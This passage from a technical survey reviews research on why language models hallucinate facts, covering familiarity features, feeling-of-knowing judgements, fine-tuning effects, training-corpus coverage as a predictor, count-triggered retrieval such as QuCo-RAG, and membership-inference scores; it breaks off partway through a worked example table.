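Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

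The same circuit can fail without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about the less well-known Josh Batson, it declined. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and the model refused once the researchers had weakened them substantially. On this account, the familiar name suppressed the refusal, and the model then gave a plausible title. Karpathy's papers are widely discussed online, so the training data very probably contained some of their titles. If so, the model hallucinated because it had not learned those titles or could not recall them, and the signal that should have prevented this responded to his name rather than to whether the model knew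 his papers.

That is a single case, and some interventions did not work as the account predicts. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Most effects required changes much larger than the features' natural activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiar names and unreliable facts

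The Karpathy case would matter little if familiarity and accuracy nearly always went together. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured both in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka measured how evenly activity was spread over the neurons of a layer before the model produced any answer. The better of two such measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every category and model, and did as well on famous versus obscure names. With so few names and many layers to choose from, luck alone could produce an AUROC of about 0.7, far below these results.

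The answers were much worse than the signal. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the result as correct only if all five passed.

| Model size | Famous athletes correct, strict marking | Famous athletes correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model thus distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but answered few or no questions about the famous ones correctly. Strict scoring exaggerates this gap because it penalises answers that ran into a length limit, but the gap also appears under lenient scoring. Among the famous athletes, the spread of activity separated correct answers from hallucinations no better than the entropy of the first answer token did. Semantic entropy reached 0.87 at best, and a probe reached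 0.93 in the largest model but gave inconsistent results elsewhere.

The models also did not act on the signal. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, but refused only twice and hedged once. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives a smaller example of a model being wrong about a familiar entity. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering with entity features works on this false belief too.

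Some models hold back more about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of a model's statements that are correct (precision) and the share of the reference facts that it states (recall), with entities ranked by their number of Wikidata statements. From the most to the least popular third of entities, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 0.387 to 0.242, but its precision fell only from 0.792 to 0.757, so it said less about obscure entities and was nearly as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell further, from 0.630 to 0.512. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests how well models recognise names, found a similar division. Refusals generally became rarer as recognition rose, but one cluster of models never refused and wrote a confident biography every time. Whether a familiarity signal leads to abstention seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

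### Reading frequency from representations

None of these experiments compared a signal with counts from the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did so for a different property, the simplicity of the step from a subject to an answer. A model passes through many layers between "Miles Davis plays the" and "trumpet". For some relations, one linear map approximates the whole computation for nearly every subject:

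$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the hidden state for the subject in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state, from which the model produces the answer. To estimate $W$, the researchers averaged the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$ over eight examples and rescaled the result. They tested the map by using it to edit a subject's hidden state, for instance so that the model would give Davis's instrument as the guitar. The share of such edits that succeed is the map's causality score.

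In OLMo models, a relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and answers occurred together in training sequences. The correlation was 0.66 with mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 with mentions of the answer alone. The average score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in the older model GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training this happened. A model can still answer well when the causality score is low. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B got 84% of them right with five examples in the prompt, but the relation's causality score was 0.44.

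Merullo and colleagues then tried to use a model to estimate term frequencies in its training data. They trained a regression on causality and similar scores, the model's accuracy, and the log-probability of the correct answer, and tested it on relations left out of the fitting. Its estimate of how often the answer term occurred was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. A regression on accuracy and log-probability alone did barely better than always predicting the average. Some of the predictive power also carried over between models.

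| Predicted count, within a factor of ten | Linear-map scores | Log-probability and accuracy | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer term, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Answer term, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and answer together, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and answer together, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

In each row, the regression was trained on the other model. Individual predictions could be far off. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The regression predicted 5,826 occurrences when the question was who Prince William's mother was, but 131 when the question was who Prince Harry's mother was.

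The method therefore works best for mentions of the answer. For co-occurrence, which better predicts learning, the regression was barely more accurate than predicting the average. It also needs the correct answer to compute some of its inputs. It could help an outsider estimate what a closed corpus contains, but it could not help a user detect a false answer about Reisz.

### Asking a model how popular something is

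A simpler way to estimate how often a model saw an entity in training is to ask the model how popular the entity is. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. For each type, they kept the 200 least and 200 most mentioned entities from a random sample, 2,000 in all. They asked a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and to say which of two entities was more popular. They turned the pairwise choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of entity scores that best accounts for those choices.

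These are the average rank correlations with counted mentions, where 1 would mean an identical order:

| Ranking | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B, direct score | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B, direct score | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

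The figures in the first column overstate how well every method does, because the sample left out the middle of the range and a ranking can score well just by telling rare entities from common ones. Within the least mentioned group, where hallucinations are a greater risk, even the best ranking has a correlation of only about 0.3. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than real-world popularity. The table does not compare the judgements with page views directly, so it supports only the narrower claim that pairwise judgements mostly match the counts better than page views do.

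### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that an answer is within reach before they have produced it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, define a counterpart for models without implying that they feel anything. They ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly and compute

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

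P(True) is applied to a proposed answer, whereas $J$ is applied to the question before an answer is proposed. Unlike an entity feature, $J$ can differ between two questions about the same person.

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to locate the judgement in the model. They corrupted the tokens that name the subject, restored the original hidden states one layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration recovered the original yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the effect was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research using the same technique had placed factual associations about one third of the way through, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found entity recognition in Gemma. This order suggests that a model first processes the name and retrieves what it can, then forms the judgement. But the peak's position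 depends partly on the prompt and on which tokens the researchers restore, and the late signal appeared whether the judgement was right or wrong.

Fu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to make this judgement, then tested what changes it. They collected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Average $J$ was 0.41 where the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where they were nearly all the same. A model that always gives the same wrong answer, such as "Graz", would therefore tend to rate itself as able to answer. Semantic entropy has the same weakness. Text placed before the question also changed the judgement.

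| Text before the question | Average $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words cut $J$ by more than two thirds while accuracy rose slightly. False but relevant sentences raised $J$ most, while accuracy fell. The judgement carries some information about what the model can recall, but it also responds to how much relevant-looking material is available. Fu and colleagues did not run these tests on the original model, so their training may have caused this sensitivity.

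### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often teach a finished model newer facts by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on trivia questions and answers, then tested them on other questions. The last column shows the result when they followed this factual training with training on the judgement itself.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change after factual training | AUROC of $J$ before | Change after factual training | Change after both |
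|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 points | 0.519 | −0.016 | +0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 points | 0.529 | −0.035 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 points | 0.739 | −0.220 | +0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 points | 0.724 | −0.042 | +0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 points | 0.762 | +0.004 | +0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 points | 0.819 | −0.026 | +0.020 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | +2 points | 0.672 | −0.038 | +0.063 |

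Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six of them the judgement became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the declines are small, and the two smallest models were close to guessing from the start. In a second set-up, however, the 3B model's score fell from 0.724 to 0.519 and the 7B model's from 0.735 to 0.592, so the larger losses don't look like an accident of one run. Because the test questions were not in the fine-tuning data, the higher accuracy probably comes more from better recall of facts the models had already learned than from new knowledge.

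More training can also damage recall. After five passes through 5,000 questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.4% of them correctly, up from 68.0%, but its accuracy on other questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. On those other questions, the AUROC of $J$ fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and the AUROC of an answer's probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541. Semantic entropy scored 0.526 after the update. A confidence measure that works on one version of a model may therefore be barely better than chance on the next version.

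Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models hallucinate about facts they used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this and looked for the cause. They sorted facts by the earlier study's method, which asks each question many times with different example questions in the prompt. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if the model is right every time and "Unknown" if it never is, with two grades in between. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When the model was trained without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

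Training on new facts may cause errors about old ones because it teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, or because the new facts use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by attaching new facts either to invented names that resembled real ones or to random identifiers. After learning that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. With random identifiers, there was almost no forgetting, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing or a shortage of storage would have caused forgetting with random identifiers too, so the main cause appears to be interference between entities with similar representations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence consistent with this explanation, in which newly learned answers became more probable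 even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the output probabilities it had before learning the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones. These remedies preserve recall, but the experiments did not test whether they also preserve the model's judgement of what it can recall.

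Fu and colleagues found that protecting a model's recall was not enough to protect its judgement, $J$. When they corrected only the wrong part of each of the model's own answers, accuracy on other questions held at 67.9%, but the AUROC of $J$ still fell from 0.688 to 0.603. Training the judgement on successive versions of the model as it learned raised the AUROC to 0.770, and a further stage of training raised it to 0.809. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 when the judgement was trained only after the first round, but stayed near 0.80 when it was retrained after each round. The approach did not work for two older Llama 2 models, which reached 63.5% and 70.1% accuracy after the same kinds of training used on the seven models, but whose judgement still had an AUROC of 0.500.

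## Predicting hallucinations from training-data coverage

Fine-tuning can make a confidence measure less reliable, but it does not change how often a phrase occurs in the model's original training text. A warning based on that text would therefore be more stable, if it worked. The easiest candidate to measure is coverage, which is how much of the wording of a question or answer occurs in the corpus. Measuring it takes an index and some counting, without having to decide which passages state the fact. Zhang and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts false answers, and whether it improves on predictions made from an answer's log-probability alone.

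### Two ways to score coverage

The study used the RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 1.3-trillion-token index of their training text. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions with no accompanying document. In CoQA, the answer is a short piece of a supplied passage, so it tests reading more than factual recall.

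For each question, Zhang and colleagues looked up every n-gram (a run of $n$ tokens) from one to five tokens long. For each answer, which is usually shorter, they looked up runs of one and two tokens and the answer as a whole. They also had GPT-4o list key phrases for each question, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto". The simpler of their two scores is the average raw count,

$$S_{\text{raw}}(z) = \frac{1}{|G(z)|}\sum_{g \in G(z)} \text{Count}(g),$$

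where $z$ is the question or answer and $G(z)$ is the set of phrases taken from it. One common phrase can swamp this average. A TriviaQA-style question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, "Published on Feb 21, 1848", contains the 3-gram "21, 1848", which occurs 4,649 times in the corpus. It also contains "Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens and which occurs 1,616,091 times. Over the five 3-grams whose counts the paper prints, the average is 343,756, and "Manifesto" supplies 94% of it.

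The second score treats the corpus as an old-fashioned language model that predicts each token from the few before it:

$$S_{\text{ng}}(z) = \frac{1}{T-n+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n+1} \log\frac{\text{Count}(g_t^{n})+\epsilon}{\text{Count}(g_t^{n-1})+\epsilon}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in $z$, $g_t^n$ is the n-gram that starts at position $t$, and $g_t^{n-1}$ is the same n-gram without its last token. If "born in" occurred a million times and "born in Linz" 500 times, the term for "born in Linz" would be $\log 0.0005$, or −7.6. The constant $\epsilon$, set at $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, but it also gives some absent n-grams the best possible value. An absent n-gram whose opening occurs 100 times contributes −23, but if the opening is absent too, the ratio is $\epsilon/\epsilon$ and the term is zero. About a fifth of the 4-grams in NQ-Open questions never occur in the corpus, so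 many 5-grams get a zero this way. Zhang and colleagues found that 5-grams predicted worse than 3-grams or 4-grams and attributed this to sparse data, but the smoothing may also have contributed.

### Coverage on its own

An answer's log-probability had a higher AUROC than any coverage feature on all three question sets. Coverage of the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two open sets and was no better than chance on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the average 3-gram score differed significantly between questions the model got right and wrong ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$), but the two distributions overlapped so much that the score is of little use for judging a single question.

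The count of the whole answer predicted hallucinations well only on CoQA with exact-match scoring, and it did noticeably less well there under the looser scoring rule. Part of that success may come from the scoring itself, because a wordy answer is more likely to fail an exact match and also less likely to occur verbatim in any corpus.

Up to a point, answers that occurred more often in the corpus were more often right, but the most frequent answers were often false. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorised or templated text. A string that occurs many millions of times is rarely the name of a person or place, and is more likely to be a fragment such as "Q:". The models sometimes produced this fragment instead of an answer because the examples in their prompt had that format. Answer priors probably contribute too, since a fallback answer such as "Vienna" has a high count because the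 city is famous, whoever the question is about.

### Coverage added to log-probability

A weak predictor can still help a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, first using the answer's log-probability alone and then with more features. One type of classifier was a decision tree of depth 3, which sorts answers using up to three yes-or-no tests on their scores. Unlike a single cut-off, a tree can handle a relation that rises and then falls. Each data set held equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The results below are for the 7B model with exact-match marking, with the standard deviation over five random splits of the data.

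| Question set | Cut-off on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree, raw counts added | Tree, n-gram scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.772 ± 0.025 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.552 ± 0.141 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

On TriviaQA and CoQA, raw counts improve accuracy by a point or two, which is about as much as it varies between splits. The n-gram scores add nothing on those sets and lower accuracy on NQ-Open. The only substantial evidence for coverage as a predictor is therefore the 14-point gain from raw counts on NQ-Open.

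That gain is smaller when measured against a better baseline. A plain cut-off on log-probability scored 0.642, higher than the tree that used the same number. The cut-off's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.126, and the test sets seem to have been tiny. All the NQ-Open accuracies for trees and cut-offs are multiples of 1/165, as they would be with five test sets of 33 questions. If so, the improvement from 0.642 to 0.727 amounts to 14 answers out of 165, or fewer than three per test set.

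The improvement also cannot be attributed to the counts alone, because the fuller tree received the log-probability of the question as well. This measures how typical the question's wording is for the model and can be computed without a corpus. Zhang and colleagues do not report a tree that uses both log-probabilities without the counts, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the counts and how much from the question's log-probability. They also chose the count features with the best AUROC and do not describe using a separate set of questions to make that choice.

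With the looser marking rule, raw counts again raised the depth-3 tree's score on NQ-Open for the 7B model, from 0.501 to 0.610, but lowered it for the 3B model, from 0.602 to 0.551. Both models were trained on the same text, so the reversal suggests that raw counts are not a dependable signal.

Zhang and colleagues examined one of the NQ-Open trees. One branch isolated 57 false outputs within a narrow range of two-token scores, and every example they print from it is just the string "Q:". These are formatting failures, which a program could catch by comparing the output with that string. The researchers also trained 200 trees on resampled data and counted the test answers on which all 200 agreed. The trees agreed on none when they used log-probability alone, and on 6% when they used the fuller features, which would be two questions out of 33.

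Exact-match marking also adds some noise because it counts some valid answers as wrong. The experiment compared coverage only with log-probability, so it does not show whether coverage would add anything to semantic entropy or P(True).

### Searching when the counts are low

Some systems use corpus counts to decide when a model should look something up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection such as Wikipedia and adds the results to the model's prompt. Searching for everything is slow and can bring in misleading text, so many systems search only when a trigger, in effect a hallucination predictor, suggests that the model's recall is unreliable. Most of these triggers rely on the model's confidence. For example, FLARE searches when a token has low probability, and DRAGIN combines entropy with attention weights.

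Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, replaced confidence with counts from the 4-trillion-token corpus of OLMo 2. Their system has two stages:

1. Before the model answers, a small extraction model lists the entities in the question. The system searches Wikipedia if their average number of mentions in the corpus is below 1,000.
2. After each sentence of the answer, the extraction model reduces the sentence to triplets of head, relation and tail, such as "Reisz, born in, Graz". If any triplet's head and tail never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, the system searches for the head and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

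In symbols, the second stage fires when

$$\min_{(h,r,t)} \text{cooc}(h,t) < 1,$$

where $\text{cooc}(h,t)$ counts the passages that contain both head and tail. The relation $r$ plays no part in the count, because people phrase relations in too many ways for an exact search to find them.

Min and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without a search, the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and then invented a mother for him. DRAGIN treated the wrong director's name as certain and searched only at the mother's name, so its query contained the first error. In QuCo-RAG, the film's low count in the corpus prompted a search that produced the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. Because the two names never occurred together in the corpus, QuCo-RAG searched for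 "Xawery Żuławski mother", which led to the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

The main tests used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets that require several facts per answer. The figures are percentages of exact matches, and the third row gives the best score among four confidence-based systems in each column.

| When the system searches | 2Wiki, 7B | 2Wiki, 13B | 2Wiki, 32B | HotpotQA, 7B | HotpotQA, 13B | HotpotQA, 32B |
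|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.1 | 28.5 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Once per question | 23.7 | 28.9 | 37.4 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| On low confidence | 25.3 | 29.7 | 36.0 | 25.1 | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| On low counts (QuCo-RAG) | 32.7 | 41.7 | 46.8 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG also did best on a set of biomedical questions, with 66.4% accuracy compared with FLARE's 63.4%, while using about a ninth as many tokens. The system clearly works, but it is harder to establish how much of its advantage comes from the trigger.

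With the 7B model on 2Wiki, QuCo-RAG searched 2.61 times per question, while the confidence-based systems searched between 1.03 and 1.39 times. More searching alone does not explain the result, because a system that searched after every sentence averaged 4.96 searches per question and scored only 21.1%. That system used the whole last sentence as its query, including any errors, whereas QuCo-RAG leaves out the suspect answer. The difference shows up among the 180 questions whose entities never occur in the corpus, where searching after every sentence raised exact matches from 12.8% to just 14.4%, while QuCo-RAG reached 22.8% with half as many searches. Better timing cannot explain this gap, because the other system searched at every opportunity.

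Used alone, the first stage scored 27.6% with 0.76 searches per question, compared with 23.7% from always searching once. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that entity frequency picks out the right questions to search for, but their breakdown by frequency suggests otherwise. Combining the always-search results for the 751 questions below the threshold of 1,000 mentions with the never-search results for the other 249 gives 224 correct answers, or 22.4%, slightly worse than the 23.5% that always searching scored in the same breakdown. Choosing questions by frequency would thus have gained nothing over always searching, and the reported 27.6% must be partly due to other differences between the systems. Raising the threshold from a thousand mentions to ten million changed exact matches by half a point at most.

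The co-occurrence check in the second stage contributes more than the first stage, because removing it lowers performance by 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 for removing the first stage. Min and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences in 200 wrong answers from each question set. The check had caught only 52% of these sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2Wiki. In most of the cases it missed, the head and tail entities occurred together in the corpus, but in a different relation.

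Searching the corpus for head, relation and tail as one phrase raised those detection rates to 81% and 77%. It also increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%, while exact matches rose by only about two points. Few true sentences occur in a corpus in exactly that form, so the stricter check probably raises many false alarms. The analysis covered only wrong answers, so it can't show how many false alarms there are or provide an AUROC to compare with that of log-probability.

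### A direct comparison of triggers

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, came closer to isolating the trigger. They kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B) and search engine fixed and trained classifiers to decide whether to search before answering. One classifier used how often the question's entities and its rarest n-gram occur in a reference text collection. Another used token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table gives the percentage of outputs containing the right answer, on 500 questions from each set.

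| Question set | Never search | Always search | Frequency | Token entropy | Perfect choice | Share searched, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 60.8 | 96% |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 99% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 73.6 | 4% |
| 2Wiki | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 84% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 | 94% |
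| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 16.4 | 96% |

Frequency came slightly behind token entropy on all six sets, by one to nine questions out of 500. The last column suggests that the frequency classifier did little choosing between questions. It learned whether searching helped on a given set, then searched for nearly every question or almost none. Marina and colleagues stress that frequency takes no extra call to the model, while token entropy takes up to one per question. Combining confidence with frequency and other outside information brought no clear improvement. The gap between any trigger and a perfect choice of when to search, 10 points on Natural Questions, is far larger than the gap between any two triggers.

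These frequencies came from a general collection of text because Meta has not released Llama's training corpus, which might give better results. The comparison is still a useful check on QuCo-RAG's results, because rival systems can perform very differently when different researchers test them. Marina and colleagues found that DRAGIN raised accuracy on 2Wiki from 31.8% to 45.6%. In Min and colleagues' tests with the slightly older Llama 3 8B, DRAGIN lowered exact matches on the same question set from 29.5% to 27.9%. Confidence triggers also did well in *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), where they beat more elaborate systems on questions that need one fact and matched them on questions that need several, often with a fraction of the computation.

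Min and colleagues suggest that a model could also use the counts to decline a question when the corpus offers no support for its answer, but they did not test this. It would be a harder test than retrieval, because a false alarm would make the model withhold a correct answer instead of only taking a little extra time.

### Answers with no similar training text

Searching a corpus for an answer's exact phrases can miss support, because the corpus may state the same fact in different words. *Un-Attributability* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for model outputs that have no semantically similar passage anywhere in the training text.

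Their method splits the corpus into passages of up to 512 tokens and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a given output, it retrieves the 100 nearest passages and compares them with the output more finely, token by token. If $\tilde{s}(q)$ is the best match for a piece $q$ of the output, divided by its length, the score is

$$N = \operatorname{median}_{q}\left[\frac{\tilde{s}(q)}{\mu_B}\right],$$

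where $\mu_B$ is the average best match for comparable text written by people. A value below 1 means that the output is further from the training text than human writing is.

The method gave lower scores for chat versions than for base models in SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training corpora. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, most models' correct answers were less similar to the training text than the reference answers were, so a true answer can lack any close match. Davydov and colleagues scored only correct answers on this set because nonsense is also unlike the training text, and a low score would not distinguish it from a correct answer. Their experiment therefore measures novelty and does not test whether the score predicts hallucinations.

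One of their examples shows why it would be hard to predict hallucinations from these scores. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model replied that it is not harmful, and the answer scored 4.88. The chat version warned of a blockage in the digestive system, and its answer scored 0.51. The benchmark marked both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system. A reader could take the low score to mean either that the explanation is original or that it is doubtful.

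### High coverage for false answers

Co-occurrence counts don't capture what a passage says about the two names. QuCo-RAG missed wrong relations for this reason, and negation should cause similar misses. For example, a note that "Reisz was not born in Graz, as older catalogues state" adds to the count for Reisz and Graz. Searching by meaning may not help much, because a sentence and its denial share a subject and most of their words, and could easily have similar embeddings. None of these experiments tests negation separately, so its share of the errors is unknown.

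The corpus may also state the falsehood outright. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models repeat familiar misconceptions. These are familiar because many people have written them down. Such an answer would count as well supported on every score in this section, and better matching would only make it appear better supported, because the training text does contain the claim.

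Common words inflate raw counts but carry no information about the fact. When Zhang and colleagues discarded phrases made up mostly of words like "the" and "of", AUROC improved slightly, mainly for short n-grams, and their conclusions stayed the same.

### Low coverage for true answers

Paraphrase can make a fact look unsupported when the corpus states it in other words. The RedPajama corpus lacks 44% of the 5-grams in NQ-Open questions and 55% of the key phrases that GPT-4o extracted from those questions. One missing phrase is "completion of tower of london", though the corpus surely covers the Tower of London. Aliases have a similar effect and can trigger unnecessary searches in QuCo-RAG. Events that happened after the corpus was collected always look unsupported.

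An index of the pretraining corpus also leaves out whatever the model learned afterwards. According to *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), the 13-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2 was trained on three further datasets: example conversations, preference comparisons and mathematics problems. A fact found only in these datasets would have a count of zero in the pretraining index. And if fine-tuning makes a model forget a fact, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the fact's count stays the same.

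### Counting in someone else's corpus

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so they have to count occurrences in a substitute corpus. Min and colleagues used counts from OLMo 2's training corpus with models from other developers, and their method, QuCo-RAG, still improved results. On 2Wiki, it raised exact matches from 26.4% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 50.1% to 59.7% for GPT-5-chat. They attribute these gains to the overlap between large web corpora, which draw on many of the same sources.

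Corpora with overlapping sources can still differ in how often they contain the same text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* compares how often 747 sentences from six novels occur in the corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia, another open model family, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.15. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one corpus and about ten times in the other. Counts of names may agree better than counts of sentences from novels, and QuCo-RAG's second stage only checks whether a count is zero, but a substitute corpus is still a poor guide to how often a text appears in a particular model's training data.

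The substitute may work for a simpler reason. If 4 trillion tokens of web text never mention Xawery Żuławski near an "Anna Żuławski", that is evidence against her being his mother, whichever model made the claim. The check would then be a rough comparison of the answer with a very large body of text, and it could succeed even if the model had not been trained on any of that text.

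## Membership inference as a test of what a model has seen

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data for a particular biography of Anton Reisz, and another developer's corpus is a poor guide to what it contains. Membership inference uses the model's behaviour instead. Training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it learns from, so an unusually high probability suggests that the model trained on a text. Researchers call a text from the training data a member and any other text a non-member.

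Most of the interest in membership inference comes from copyright disputes and from test questions that leak into training data. Its use for hallucinations is less direct. If the biography gives Reisz's birthplace and was in the training data, the model at least had a chance to learn the answer. How much that helps depends on how well the scores detect membership, and on how much a text's membership reveals about whether the model learned a particular fact.

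### Five membership scores

The simplest score is the average loss, which for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, list five scores built from such token probabilities.

| Score | Formula | Members tend to score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $L(x)$ | Low |
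| Zlib ratio | $L(x)/\text{zlib}(x)$ | Low |
| Reference-model ratio | $L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$ | Low |
| Min-K% | Average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the $k$% least probable tokens | Low |
| Min-K%++ | Average of $(\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$ over the $k$% lowest values | High |

Loss alone can't distinguish memorised text from text that is easy to predict, such as a list of the months, which has a low loss in any model. Two of the scores correct for this by estimating how predictable the text is. The first uses $\text{zlib}(x)$, the text's size in bytes after compression with the ordinary program zlib, which is small for repetitive text. This size also grows with length, so the ratio is fair only between texts of similar length. The reference-model ratio uses a second model that did not train on the text, and is a ratio of probabilities written as a difference of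 logarithms.

Min-K% keeps only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains a few very surprising words. Min-K%++ also adjusts for the alternatives at each position, using the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

Take "Reisz was born in Linz" as a text of five tokens, with these invented probabilities:

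| Token | Probability, target model | Natural logarithm | Probability, reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisz | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| born | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| in | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 |
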